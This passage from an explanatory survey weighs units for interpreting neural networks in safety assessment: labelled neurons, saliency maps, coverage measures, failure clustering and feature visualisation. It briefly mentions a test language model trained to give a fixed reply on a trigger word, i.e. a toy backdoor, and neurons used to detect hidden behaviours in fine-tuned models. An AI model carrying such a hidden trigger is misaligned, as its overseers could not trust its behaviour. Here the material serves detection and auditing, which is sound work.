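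Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity tests for 18 metrics that score a neuron's label. They started with correct labels for which inputs contain a concept. For the missing-labels test, they removed half of these labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. For the extra-labels test, they added the concept label to random inputs until it was twice as common, which makes the concept too broad. A sensible metric's score should fall in both cases, and a metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons.

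Five metrics passed: overlap, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines the two shares in the table) and the area under the precision-recall curve (which follows both shares as the threshold for firing changes). Most of the others failed because concepts are rare. If a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 images and someone wrongly adds its label to 10 more, the label's accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%.

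Correlation passed when the researchers drew test inputs at random, but failed when they chose half the inputs from those that activated the neuron most strongly. Influential earlier work on language models had used this shortcut. With it, making the concept too broad lowered the score for only 60% of neurons.

Passing these tests does not make a metric reliable, but failing one is a good reason not to rely on that metric alone. The tests also cover only what makes a neuron fire, so a label could pass all of them and still describe a neuron that has no effect on the output.

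### The 2026 case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence against neurons as meaningful units, including evidence he had helped publish in *Zoom In*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers first studied polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements from later designs, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition,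 a network short of neurons would merge cyclists with something unrelated, such as tunnels, whereas Cammarata's networks would merge them with something similar, such as motorcyclists.

The essay reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Activations in such models can be negative or positive, so Cammarata judges each sign of a neuron separately and calls it a pole. In these audits, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

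The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Many neurons seem to grow offshoots during training. One first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection makes sense to someone who knows this history, but a user who read the label "do it yourself" would not predict that the neuron fires on "iy". The more offshoots a label may have, the harder it is to disprove by observation. The 2–4% of poles that nobody understands could also matter to a safety assessor, since a model with a million poles would have 20,000 to 40,000 of them.

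A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more rigorously on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its firings by function. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

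AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and other models tried to use it:

- Given the description, a judge could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Predicting the neuron's strong activations token by token recovered 73% of the damage from deleting it, as a share of what was recoverable.
- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

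Comparing passages where the neuron fires with random text favours broad labels, so the 95% is less impressive than it looks. If the label for the Colorado neuron were "American places", a judge would still recognise the passages about Colorado and would wrongly pick few random ones. The token-by-token test is harder to pass with a vague label. It also gives some evidence about whether a neuron affects the output as described, since it measures how well a prediction can replace the real activation. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

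Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations cause most of the effect on the output. This seems to contradict the ResNet-50 results, but the two teams measured different things. Oikarinen and Weng ranked photographs by how strongly they activated one channel, then added up every change the channel caused. Tigges and colleagues switched off many weak activations together, so small effects in opposite directions could cancel out. The networks also do different tasks, classifying photographs in one case and predicting text in the other, so each result may be right for its own network.

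### A neuron that adds "John"

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) make the case by studying what neurons output. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. When a neuron fires, it adds its own fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap estimate which words this addition makes more likely with a tool called the J-lens. They check their findings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

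One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps to produce the word "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, since passwords have nothing to do with the Bible, but it helps to produce the same word in both cases. An automatically generated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

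In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This rate covers only what a neuron adds at one moment, so a neuron that adds different things on different texts can still have a low rate. The result therefore doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning.

Labels based on outputs could help show what a neuron pushes the model to write. They help less with test coverage, because a question about the Gospel would count as covering the "John" neuron without testing the fact about passwords.

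These labels do have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which is close to what a safety assessor needs.

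### Replies to the case for neurons

Some researchers had doubted, for other reasons, that neurons are too mixed to interpret. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, like the interference that turned a cyclist and a cow into a tunnel.

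The most detailed reply, a LessWrong forum post titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the Goodfire test to 23 open models to find how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

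The post also questions the 7.8% figure from Tigges and colleagues. Their model has one expert that handles every token, and they left it untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% is enough.

Each neuron could still have a clear meaning, even if a model uses 286,000 of them to choose a word. But the evidence does show that a computation can be sparse, needing only a small share of the model's neurons, and still be hard to follow as a whole. Small circuits do exist for some tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject, but agreement is much simpler than most of what people ask of a language model.

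*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong post (testingthewaters, 2026), argues that everything depends on which texts Goodfire used. A label that works on ordinary prose may fail on gibberish, on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, or on prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards. These inputs matter most to a safety assessor, who can already predict much of what a model does with ordinary text by reading the text.

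Labels also need a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular interpretation methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a study in which a brain scanner and standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A good check on the 90% figure would be to audit an untrained network in the same way and count how many of its poles seem to have one main job. The group behind inneratom-ai has announced its own labelling study to test the figure.

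### Groups of neurons as specifications

Even if single neurons are unreliable, some small groups of neurons have functions that people can describe. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier work that found sets of neurons for arithmetic, some of which detect whether a number falls in a certain range.

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) used groups of neurons to write specifications. Their neural activation pattern for a class lists the neurons that are active on nearly all of the class's training images and those that are inactive on nearly all of them. An input follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in its listed state.

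The three-neuron example from the section on modules shows how this works. Neuron A was active on 98% of cat images and 97% of dog images, neuron B on 95% and 10%, and neuron C on 20% and 93%. If "nearly all" means at least 90%, the patterns are:

| Class | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Active | Active | Either |
| Dog | Active | Inactive | Active |

No image can follow both patterns, because B can't be active and inactive at once. Geng and colleagues used automatic provers to prove such facts about real networks, and to show that a network never gives certain wrong answers for inputs that follow a given pattern. Such a proof covers every possible input that follows the pattern, which testing can't do.

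The usual specification for such proofs requires the network to give the same answer for all images within a small distance of a reference image. Geng and colleagues found that the region around each reference image is so small that it contains hardly any test images. Using activation patterns, they could verify a large region that contained 84% of the handwritten digits in their data.

An activation pattern is precise and checkable by a program, but it describes the network's internal state, not the world. A proof that the network labels every input following the "7" pattern as a 7 doesn't show that those inputs look like a 7 to a person. A user also can't tell by looking at a digit whether the proof applies to it. While the system runs, a monitor could warn an operator whenever an input follows none of the patterns, but the operator would still have to work out why.

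### Coverage with perfectly clear neurons

If Cammarata's hypothesis held without exception, every neuron in a driving network would have one clear meaning. An assessor who saw "child", "wet tram rails" and "hand signal" on a list of the neurons that no test had activated would then know which tests to ask for. A domain expert could also object to a neuron whose meaning should not affect the answer.

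A covered neuron would be less informative. One photograph of a child in sunshine is enough to cover "child", even if the network responds incorrectly. Tests could still miss the clown in *DeepXplore*. Requiring them to cover every pair of neurons would be impractical, because a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs.

The list would also omit anything the network had failed to learn. If training had produced no neuron for wheelchairs, the list could not show one as uncovered. Code coverage likewise cannot reveal code that was never written. An assessor would have to start from a list of things that the car must recognise and then look for the neurons, as avionics developers start from requirements.

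Clear meanings would let people describe neurons, but not usefully separate them from the network. A tester can calculate one neuron's activation from its inputs, but those inputs are the activations of earlier neurons. To find out whether the "child" neuron works in fog, the tester must run every layer before it. By contrast, the speed limiter's inputs are a speed and a pedal position, which mean something outside the program.

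Composability would also be unproven. It helps that neurons add their outputs to a shared total, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. To predict a single word, an assessor might have to combine hundreds of thousands of true statements about individual neurons, and nobody has measured how much of the model's behaviour would remain unexplained.

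The evidence on stability is mixed. Shone and Dunlap report that further training reuses neuron functions that a model already has, so labels may still be valid after an update. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 language models trained from scratch that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that just 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently fired on the same inputs. Their method looked for matches between single neurons, so it would miss a function that had spread over several. In Cammarata's image networks, a small network has a single car neuron where a larger network has several narrower ones. An assessor who had approved the small network because of its car neuron would have to find out which neurons in the larger network together do the same job.

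## Saliency maps and pixels as the unit

Neurons are hidden inside the network, so users have to trust whoever labelled them. Pixels are easier to check, because anyone can see which part of a photograph shows a child and which part shows a hedge. This suggests describing a network's behaviour by the pixels that mattered. A saliency map scores each input pixel by its influence on one output, usually the network's score for one class. Software displays the pixel scores as a coloured picture, also called a heatmap.

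The simplest way to make a saliency map is to cover parts of the image. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes how Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2014. They slid a small grey square across a photograph, ran the network again at each position, and recorded how far the class score fell. The score for "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face. Bau calls such results surprising because it had been far from clear that a network would rely on such a small part of an image.

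The method takes hundreds of runs per photograph, and the choice of a grey square rather than, say, a blurred circle is arbitrary. Each result also applies to only one photograph. Later methods are much faster, but they still depend on arbitrary choices and explain only one photograph at a time.

### How the main methods compute a map

The toy network from the first section can serve as an example. Treat its two inputs as pixels, the first black (0) and the second white (1). Two of its three middle neurons are active, and together they give the output S:

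S = 2·(4x₁ + x₂) + 1·(−x₁ + x₂) = 7x₁ + 3x₂

For this image, S = 3.

**Plain gradients.** The score of a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets brighter:

scoreᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

The first pixel scores 7 and the second 3. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, but the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the pixels.

**Integrated gradients.** The analyst picks a baseline image b to represent the absence of any content, often an all-black one. The method moves from the baseline to the real image in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

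scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at b + α(x − b)

The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, the first pixel scores 0 because it doesn't change, and the second scores 3.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** This method starts with the output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. Each neuron k passes its relevance Rₖ to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

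Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ + ε)] · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is its weight into neuron k, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the toy network, the output of 3 consists of 2 from the first neuron and 1 from the third. Both neurons' activation comes entirely from the white pixel, so the method assigns the full 3 to that pixel.

**Grad-CAM.** This method scores regions rather than single pixels. It takes the feature maps Aᵏ of a late convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score over that map, and adds them up:

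αₖ = average over positions of ∂S/∂Aᵏ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one channel has an activation of 4 at the top left and an average gradient of 0.5, and another has an activation of 6 at the bottom right and an average gradient of −0.5. Multiplying each channel's activations by its average gradient and summing the channels gives 2 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right. ReLU sets the −3 to zero, so the map highlights only the top left. The map is blurry because each position in a late layer covers a whole patch of the photograph.

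The table compares the pixel methods on the toy network.

| Method | Black pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 7 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | −7 | 0 |
| LRP | 0 | 3 |

These results are all correct. Turning the black pixel white would raise the output from 3 to 10, so the pixel scores −7 against a white baseline. But a user who saw only one of the maps could conclude that the black pixel was the most important or that it was irrelevant, depending on which one they saw.

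### A score that depends on the analyst

Integrated gradients was meant to fix a weakness of plain gradients, which a network with one input can illustrate:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As a pixel's brightness x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because making the pixel slightly brighter would not change the output. A gradient map would therefore leave this pixel blank, even though the output would be 0 if the pixel were black.

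With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients averages the slope from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. With a baseline of 1, the slope is 0 throughout, so the score is 0. A baseline of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5.

The pixel mattered compared with a black pixel, but not compared with a pixel of brightness 1. Both statements are true, and what the network requires probably doesn't determine which comparison to make. A black baseline is common, but it gives every black pixel a score of 0, which is a problem if the network is meant to detect black cats.

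### Pixels against the four conditions

The effect of altering a pixel depends on its neighbours, though pixels seem separable because each can be altered alone. Altering one pixel of a pedestrian's coat will probably not change the network's output, while altering all the pedestrian's pixels removes the pedestrian from the image.

A single pixel isn't describable either. The pixel in row 40, column 60 may show a coat in one photograph and the sky in the next, so nobody could write a useful requirement for it. Pixels would also be useless for measuring test coverage, because every photograph contains all of them and a single test would reach 100%.

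A highlighted region is easier to describe than individual pixels, for example as "the dog's face". But the map shows which region influenced the output, not what the network detected there, which could be the fur, the outline or the colour. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) distinguishes explanations that identify the attributes a system used from those that also explain how it used them. It puts saliency maps in the first group and decision trees in the second.

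Saliency maps are better at exposing bad reasons for a network's output than at confirming good ones. A radiologist can object at once if the map for an X-ray highlights a hospital's watermark, but a map that highlights a broken bone doesn't show whether the network responded to the break or to something else about the bone.

The scores from integrated gradients add up exactly, but only for one image, one output and one baseline, so the sum doesn't make them composable. A map of one photograph doesn't determine the map of the next, and even many maps don't combine into a rule like "returns 0 above 90 km/h", which covers every speed above 90.

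Pixels are stable under retraining only in the trivial sense that the camera still produces them. The saliency map of the same photograph may change after retraining, and the toy network shows that two methods can disagree even when applied to one unchanged network.

### Whether a map depends on the network at all

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that any saliency method should pass. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output and working back one block at a time. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as a result. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the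 correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, failed the first test because its maps did not change no matter how many layers were randomized. When Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, its maps did change, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

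With integrated gradients, randomizing the top layers scrambled the positive and negative scores almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several more blocks were randomized. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline. In the toy network, the black pixel scores 0 against a black baseline whatever the weights are, so part of the map comes from the image alone.

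Some maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classic image-processing tool that involves no trained network. In a photograph of a bird, most of the edges belong to the bird, so people readily mistake them for the network's reasons for its output.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the first test depend on the data. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for the trained network differed from those for a random network. Failing the original test is therefore not conclusive.

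Passing the test isn't conclusive either, because even a meaningless picture computed from the weights would change with them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that maps from its own image classifier pass. This rules out the edge-detector problem for that classifier but doesn't show that the maps are right.

### What nobody can infer from a score

People often take a high score to mean that changing the feature would change the output, and a score near zero to mean that it would not. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero scores that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival risk.

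Three one-input networks show what can go wrong. Each outputs 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the input a score of 1 at x = 2 in all three.

| Network | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | None |
| 0.5x | Output rises |
| 1.5x − 2·ReLU(x − 1) | Output falls |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its average on the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

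Suppose a user wants to know whether a network reacts to a feature near a given input, and decides by some rule that looks only at the score. The rule's sensitivity is the chance that it detects a reaction when there is one, and its specificity is the chance that it reports none when there is none. Taking the worst case over all the networks in question, the theorem states:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

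Tossing a coin achieves 1, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof requires a family of networks flexible enough to behave freely away from the input, and a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood the user cares about. Ordinary neural networks meet the first requirement. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, which answer the question correctly if the changes are small enough.

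Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since worst cases may be contrived and never arise in training. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction of change at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of several real datasets, where SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

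The image result is evidence against using single pixels as the unit, but weaker evidence against using whole highlighted regions, because the experiment changed one pixel at a time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports using larger pieces. It proves that scores for separate features can fail even on very simple functions if the features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, and gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features.

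Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then changing the input and running the network many times. This is slower than computing a map, but it resembles ordinary testing and what Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square.

### Networks with known answers

For most trained networks, nobody knows what the correct map would be. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoided this problem by building small networks by hand, each with one simple behaviour, and checking whether the methods described that behaviour correctly. They compare these checks to unit tests.

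All the methods did well on a network that computes a weighted sum. They did worse when one feature could cancel another. The gradient in the hand-built network was then zero, so gradient-based methods gave no credit to either feature. A method that samples many combinations of features had less than a third of the error of the gradient-based methods.

Another network depended on whether a feature was exactly zero, as a medical system might when a patient's heart rate is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input always gives a feature whose value is zero a score of 0, so that method failed badly. Most of the other methods made no error.

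One method, DeepLIFT, scored far worse than expected on a network with irrelevant inputs. Lee and colleagues traced this to a discrepancy between the original method and its implementation in a popular software library. Correcting the calculation reduced the error from 62.9 to 0. A user of the library could easily have blamed the network for an ordinary software bug.

They also trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, about 95% of a convolutional network's scores fell on the shape. When certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds, the figure dropped to about 50%, as expected if the network had learned to use the background. This is good evidence that maps can expose a shortcut.

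For a vision transformer trained on the balanced images, only about 70% fell on the shape. Lee and colleagues suspect that the network really uses more of the background, because its design doesn't favour neighbouring pixels. But the maps could also be wrong, and the benchmark can't show which explanation is right, because they trained this network instead of building it.

For the text test, the researchers trained a language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. On a scale where 1 is perfect, deleting pieces of the prompt and rerunning the model scored 1.00 at finding the trigger, while integrated gradients scored 0.04. The task was easy for deletion because the reply depended on the presence of one word. Still, the result is consistent with the advice to run the model repeatedly instead of relying on a formula.

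### Whether maps help people predict a network

An imperfect map could still teach people something. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. They had to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar training images with the network's answers: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms.

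Half the participants also saw LRP maps of the training images. Independently of this, half saw the network's class scores. Everyone received £8, plus 50p for each correct prediction.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.1% | 60.7% |
| Share of features mentioned that a map could highlight | 54.6% | 83.9% |

The difference in correct predictions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounted to less than one extra photograph out of 14. The class scores made no significant difference, and neither the maps nor the scores made people more confident.

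Even 60.7% is lower than the 71% a person would have scored by always answering "yes", since the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly. The participants didn't know these proportions, but the comparison suggests they had learned little about the network.

Participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. (The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of mistake, which may be the figures for people who saw maps.) Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that the study wasn't designed to compare types of outcome. If the pattern holds, though, it is a serious problem for drivers, who most need to know when the system will miss something.

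Saliency maps changed what people noticed. Those who saw them talked more about legs, tails and outlines, and less about background and colour. This can mislead, because a network may fail when the whole picture is dark or has low contrast, and a map can't show that by highlighting one part of the picture. The maps were also nearly blank when the network missed the animal, because there was little evidence of it to highlight.

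The study covered only two kinds of animal, one network and one way of making maps. It also left out photographs with very high or very low scores, which pilot participants had found too easy or almost impossible. People might do better with more practice or a different method.

The most encouraging experiment that Alqaraawi and colleagues describe is by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People rightly trusted it less after seeing explanations of its mistakes. But the bias was simple and obvious. Lai and Tan found, in a study of deceptive reviews, that highlighting words in the text increased people's trust in a machine's predictions even when the words were chosen at random.

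### Using relevance to choose neurons

Maps may be more useful to engineers as input to other tools. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, use LRP to decide which neurons are worth covering. Their method has three steps:

1. Run LRP on the training images and keep the m neurons in a layer with the highest total relevance.
2. Sort each neuron's activations on the training data into clusters of similar values. An algorithm chooses the number of clusters.
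3. List every combination that takes one cluster from each neuron.

importance-driven coverage = combinations that the tests reach / all combinations

Padding or rescaling the network would not change this score, though it can change basic neuron coverage. LRP assigns no relevance to the padding, and a rescaled neuron keeps its relevance while its clusters scale by the same factor.

The number of combinations grows quickly with m, the number of neurons. Six neurons with two clusters each give 64 combinations, but all 84 neurons in one layer of LeNet-5 would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵. Testers therefore have to keep m small, and their choice of m affects the score. The same test images scored 47% with six neurons and 28% with eight.

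Gerasimou and colleagues checked that LRP identifies important neurons by altering the most relevant pixels of each image. In LeNet-5, the neurons selected with LRP changed more than four times as much as randomly selected ones. But the team had used relevance to select both the pixels and the neurons, so some agreement was to be expected.

They also compared harmless noise with adversarial examples. For LeNet-4, adding noisy copies of the test images raised coverage from 58.8% to 62.0%, and adding adversarial copies raised it to between 62.8% and 66.5%, depending on the attack. Coverage therefore seems to depend on more than the number of tests, though the smallest difference between noisy and adversarial copies was only 0.8 percentage points.

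A tester who finds a combination that no test covers still has only a list of neurons and activation ranges. Someone would have to find or make an image that produces the combination, then work out what is special about that image.

### Sorting failures by their heatmaps

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a tool that makes better use of an engineer's time. HUDD uses LRP to compute a heatmap for each image that a network got wrong, then groups images with similar heatmaps, on the theory that they share a cause of failure. The engineer then looks at a few images from each group and names the cause.

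The heatmaps score neurons in the network's inner layers, not pixels. Fahmy and colleagues chose inner layers because these layers can filter out irrelevant details such as the background.

They worked with IEE, which makes car sensors. The table shows how many of the errors an engineer would have to look at, assuming five images per group.

| Network's task | Errors | Groups | Share of errors to inspect |
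|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.8% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% |
| Points on the face | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% |

One group for the gaze network contained images of eyes looking straight ahead. None of the network's eight possible outputs was "middle centre", so it could not classify these images correctly. Structural coverage can't reveal this kind of missing functionality, but an engineer could find it by looking at a handful of pictures.

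A simulator had produced the images for three of the networks, so the researchers could check whether the images in a group shared a setting likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two answers. This was true of 87% of the groups for gaze, 57% for closed eyes and 88% for head position. Some of the remaining groups had a cause that the simulator had no setting for, so the researchers could not confirm it automatically. In two of these groups, they saw that the faces had visible white teeth, which had not appeared in the training images.

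HUDD also selects new images for retraining. Retraining on them raised the accuracy of the network that locates points on the face from 45% to 75%. Two simpler ways of choosing images reached 72% and 74%, so most of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the heatmaps.

It is also unclear how much the sorting needs heatmaps. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 ways of grouping failures. The team added known causes of failure, such as blur, darkness or a hand over the mouth, and measured each group's purity, the share of its images that had the same cause. Methods based on heatmaps mostly did worse than methods that described the images with a separate network already trained on everyday photographs. Heatmaps did badly when the cause affected the whole picture. For example,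 two blurred faces could have different heatmaps if a shadow fell on the mouth in one and on the eyes in the other.

Attaoui and colleagues recommend a method that uses no information from inside the network that failed. On failures they had not added themselves, a heatmap method produced the purest groups of images, at 92% compared with 87% for the recommended method. But the heatmap method found only 91% of the causes, while the recommended method found all of them. Their preference is reasonable for safety work, where missing a cause is worse than having a few stray images in a group.

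With either approach, a person still has to put the cause into words. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) goes further and derives expressions for what the failing images have in common, presumably using simulator settings that people had already named. Without a simulator, an engineer has to notice from a group of photographs that, for example, they all show a child seat with a bag in it. A safety assessor can act on that description by asking for more such photographs in training or for a radar sensor as a backup.

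## Feature maps and feature visualisation as the unit

A saliency map shows which part of an image mattered, but not what the network detected there. The channels of a convolutional network might provide that information. Each channel responds to the same pattern wherever it appears in the image, and a layer has far fewer channels than neurons. If one channel detected floppy ears and another snouts, an engineer could explain a decision by listing the channels that contributed to it.

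Outside the first layer or two, nobody can read that pattern from the weights, so researchers use pictures. Three kinds of picture go by similar names:

| Picture | How to make it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | Run one photograph through the network and colour each position by the channel's activation | Where the channel responds in this photograph |
| Top dataset images | Run a large collection through the network and keep the photographs with the highest average activation | What sort of photograph excites the channel |
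| Computed image | Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the channel responds strongly | A pattern that excites the channel, even if no photograph contains it |

From here on, "feature visualisation" means the computed image.

A feature map has the same weakness as a saliency map, because it shows only where the channel responded. The dataset images that activate a channel most strongly don't isolate what it responds to. For a channel that responds to fur, most of these images would show dogs, and nobody could tell whether the fur, the snout or the lawn activates it. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) recommends computed images for this reason, since an image built only to excite the channel should contain what causes the activation and leave out whatever usually appears next to it.

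### Computing an image that excites a channel

The software looks for the image x that makes this score as high as possible:

score(x) = f(x) − λ · R(x)

Here f(x) is the channel's activation, averaged over its feature map. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Starting from noise, the software repeats one step, often thousands of times:

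x ← x + ε · ∇score(x)

Here ∇score(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and ε sets the size of the step.

Without the penalty, the result is usually fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. The penalty removes the patterns, but it also partly determines what the picture shows.

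As an invented example, suppose a channel takes only two pixels as input, each with brightness between 0 and 1, and f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂. A common type of penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, so let R(x) = (x₁ − x₂)².

| λ | Best image | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White next to black (1, 0) | 2 |
| 1 | White next to mid-grey (1, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| 5 | White next to almost white (1, 0.9) | 1.1 |

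A viewer would call the channel an edge detector after seeing the first image and a brightness detector after seeing the last. It responds to both edges and brightness, since its activation also rises when both pixels brighten together. The images differ only because a person chose different values of λ.

Real penalties have similar side effects. Blurring the image at each step removes genuine edges as well as noise. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step keeps only patterns that survive such changes. The most realistic pictures come from using a second network that has learned what photographs look like, but it may then be unclear which network produced which parts of the picture. If the picture shows a whole dog, the channel might respond only to the ear, and the second network might have supplied the rest.

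A single image can also mislead by showing only one of the things that activate a channel. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a channel whose computed image shows eyes and downward curves, as if the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the software had to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel detected fur texture instead. The dataset images that activated the channel most were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's fur.

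### Explaining a decision with channels

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) proposed using feature visualisations to explain a network's individual decisions. They doubted that pixels should be the primary unit of explanation, because a pixel's meaning depends heavily on other pixels, changes with brightness and contrast, and is far removed from a concept like "Labrador". They wanted to ask whether a decision depended on a floppy ear, rather than on the colour of one pixel.

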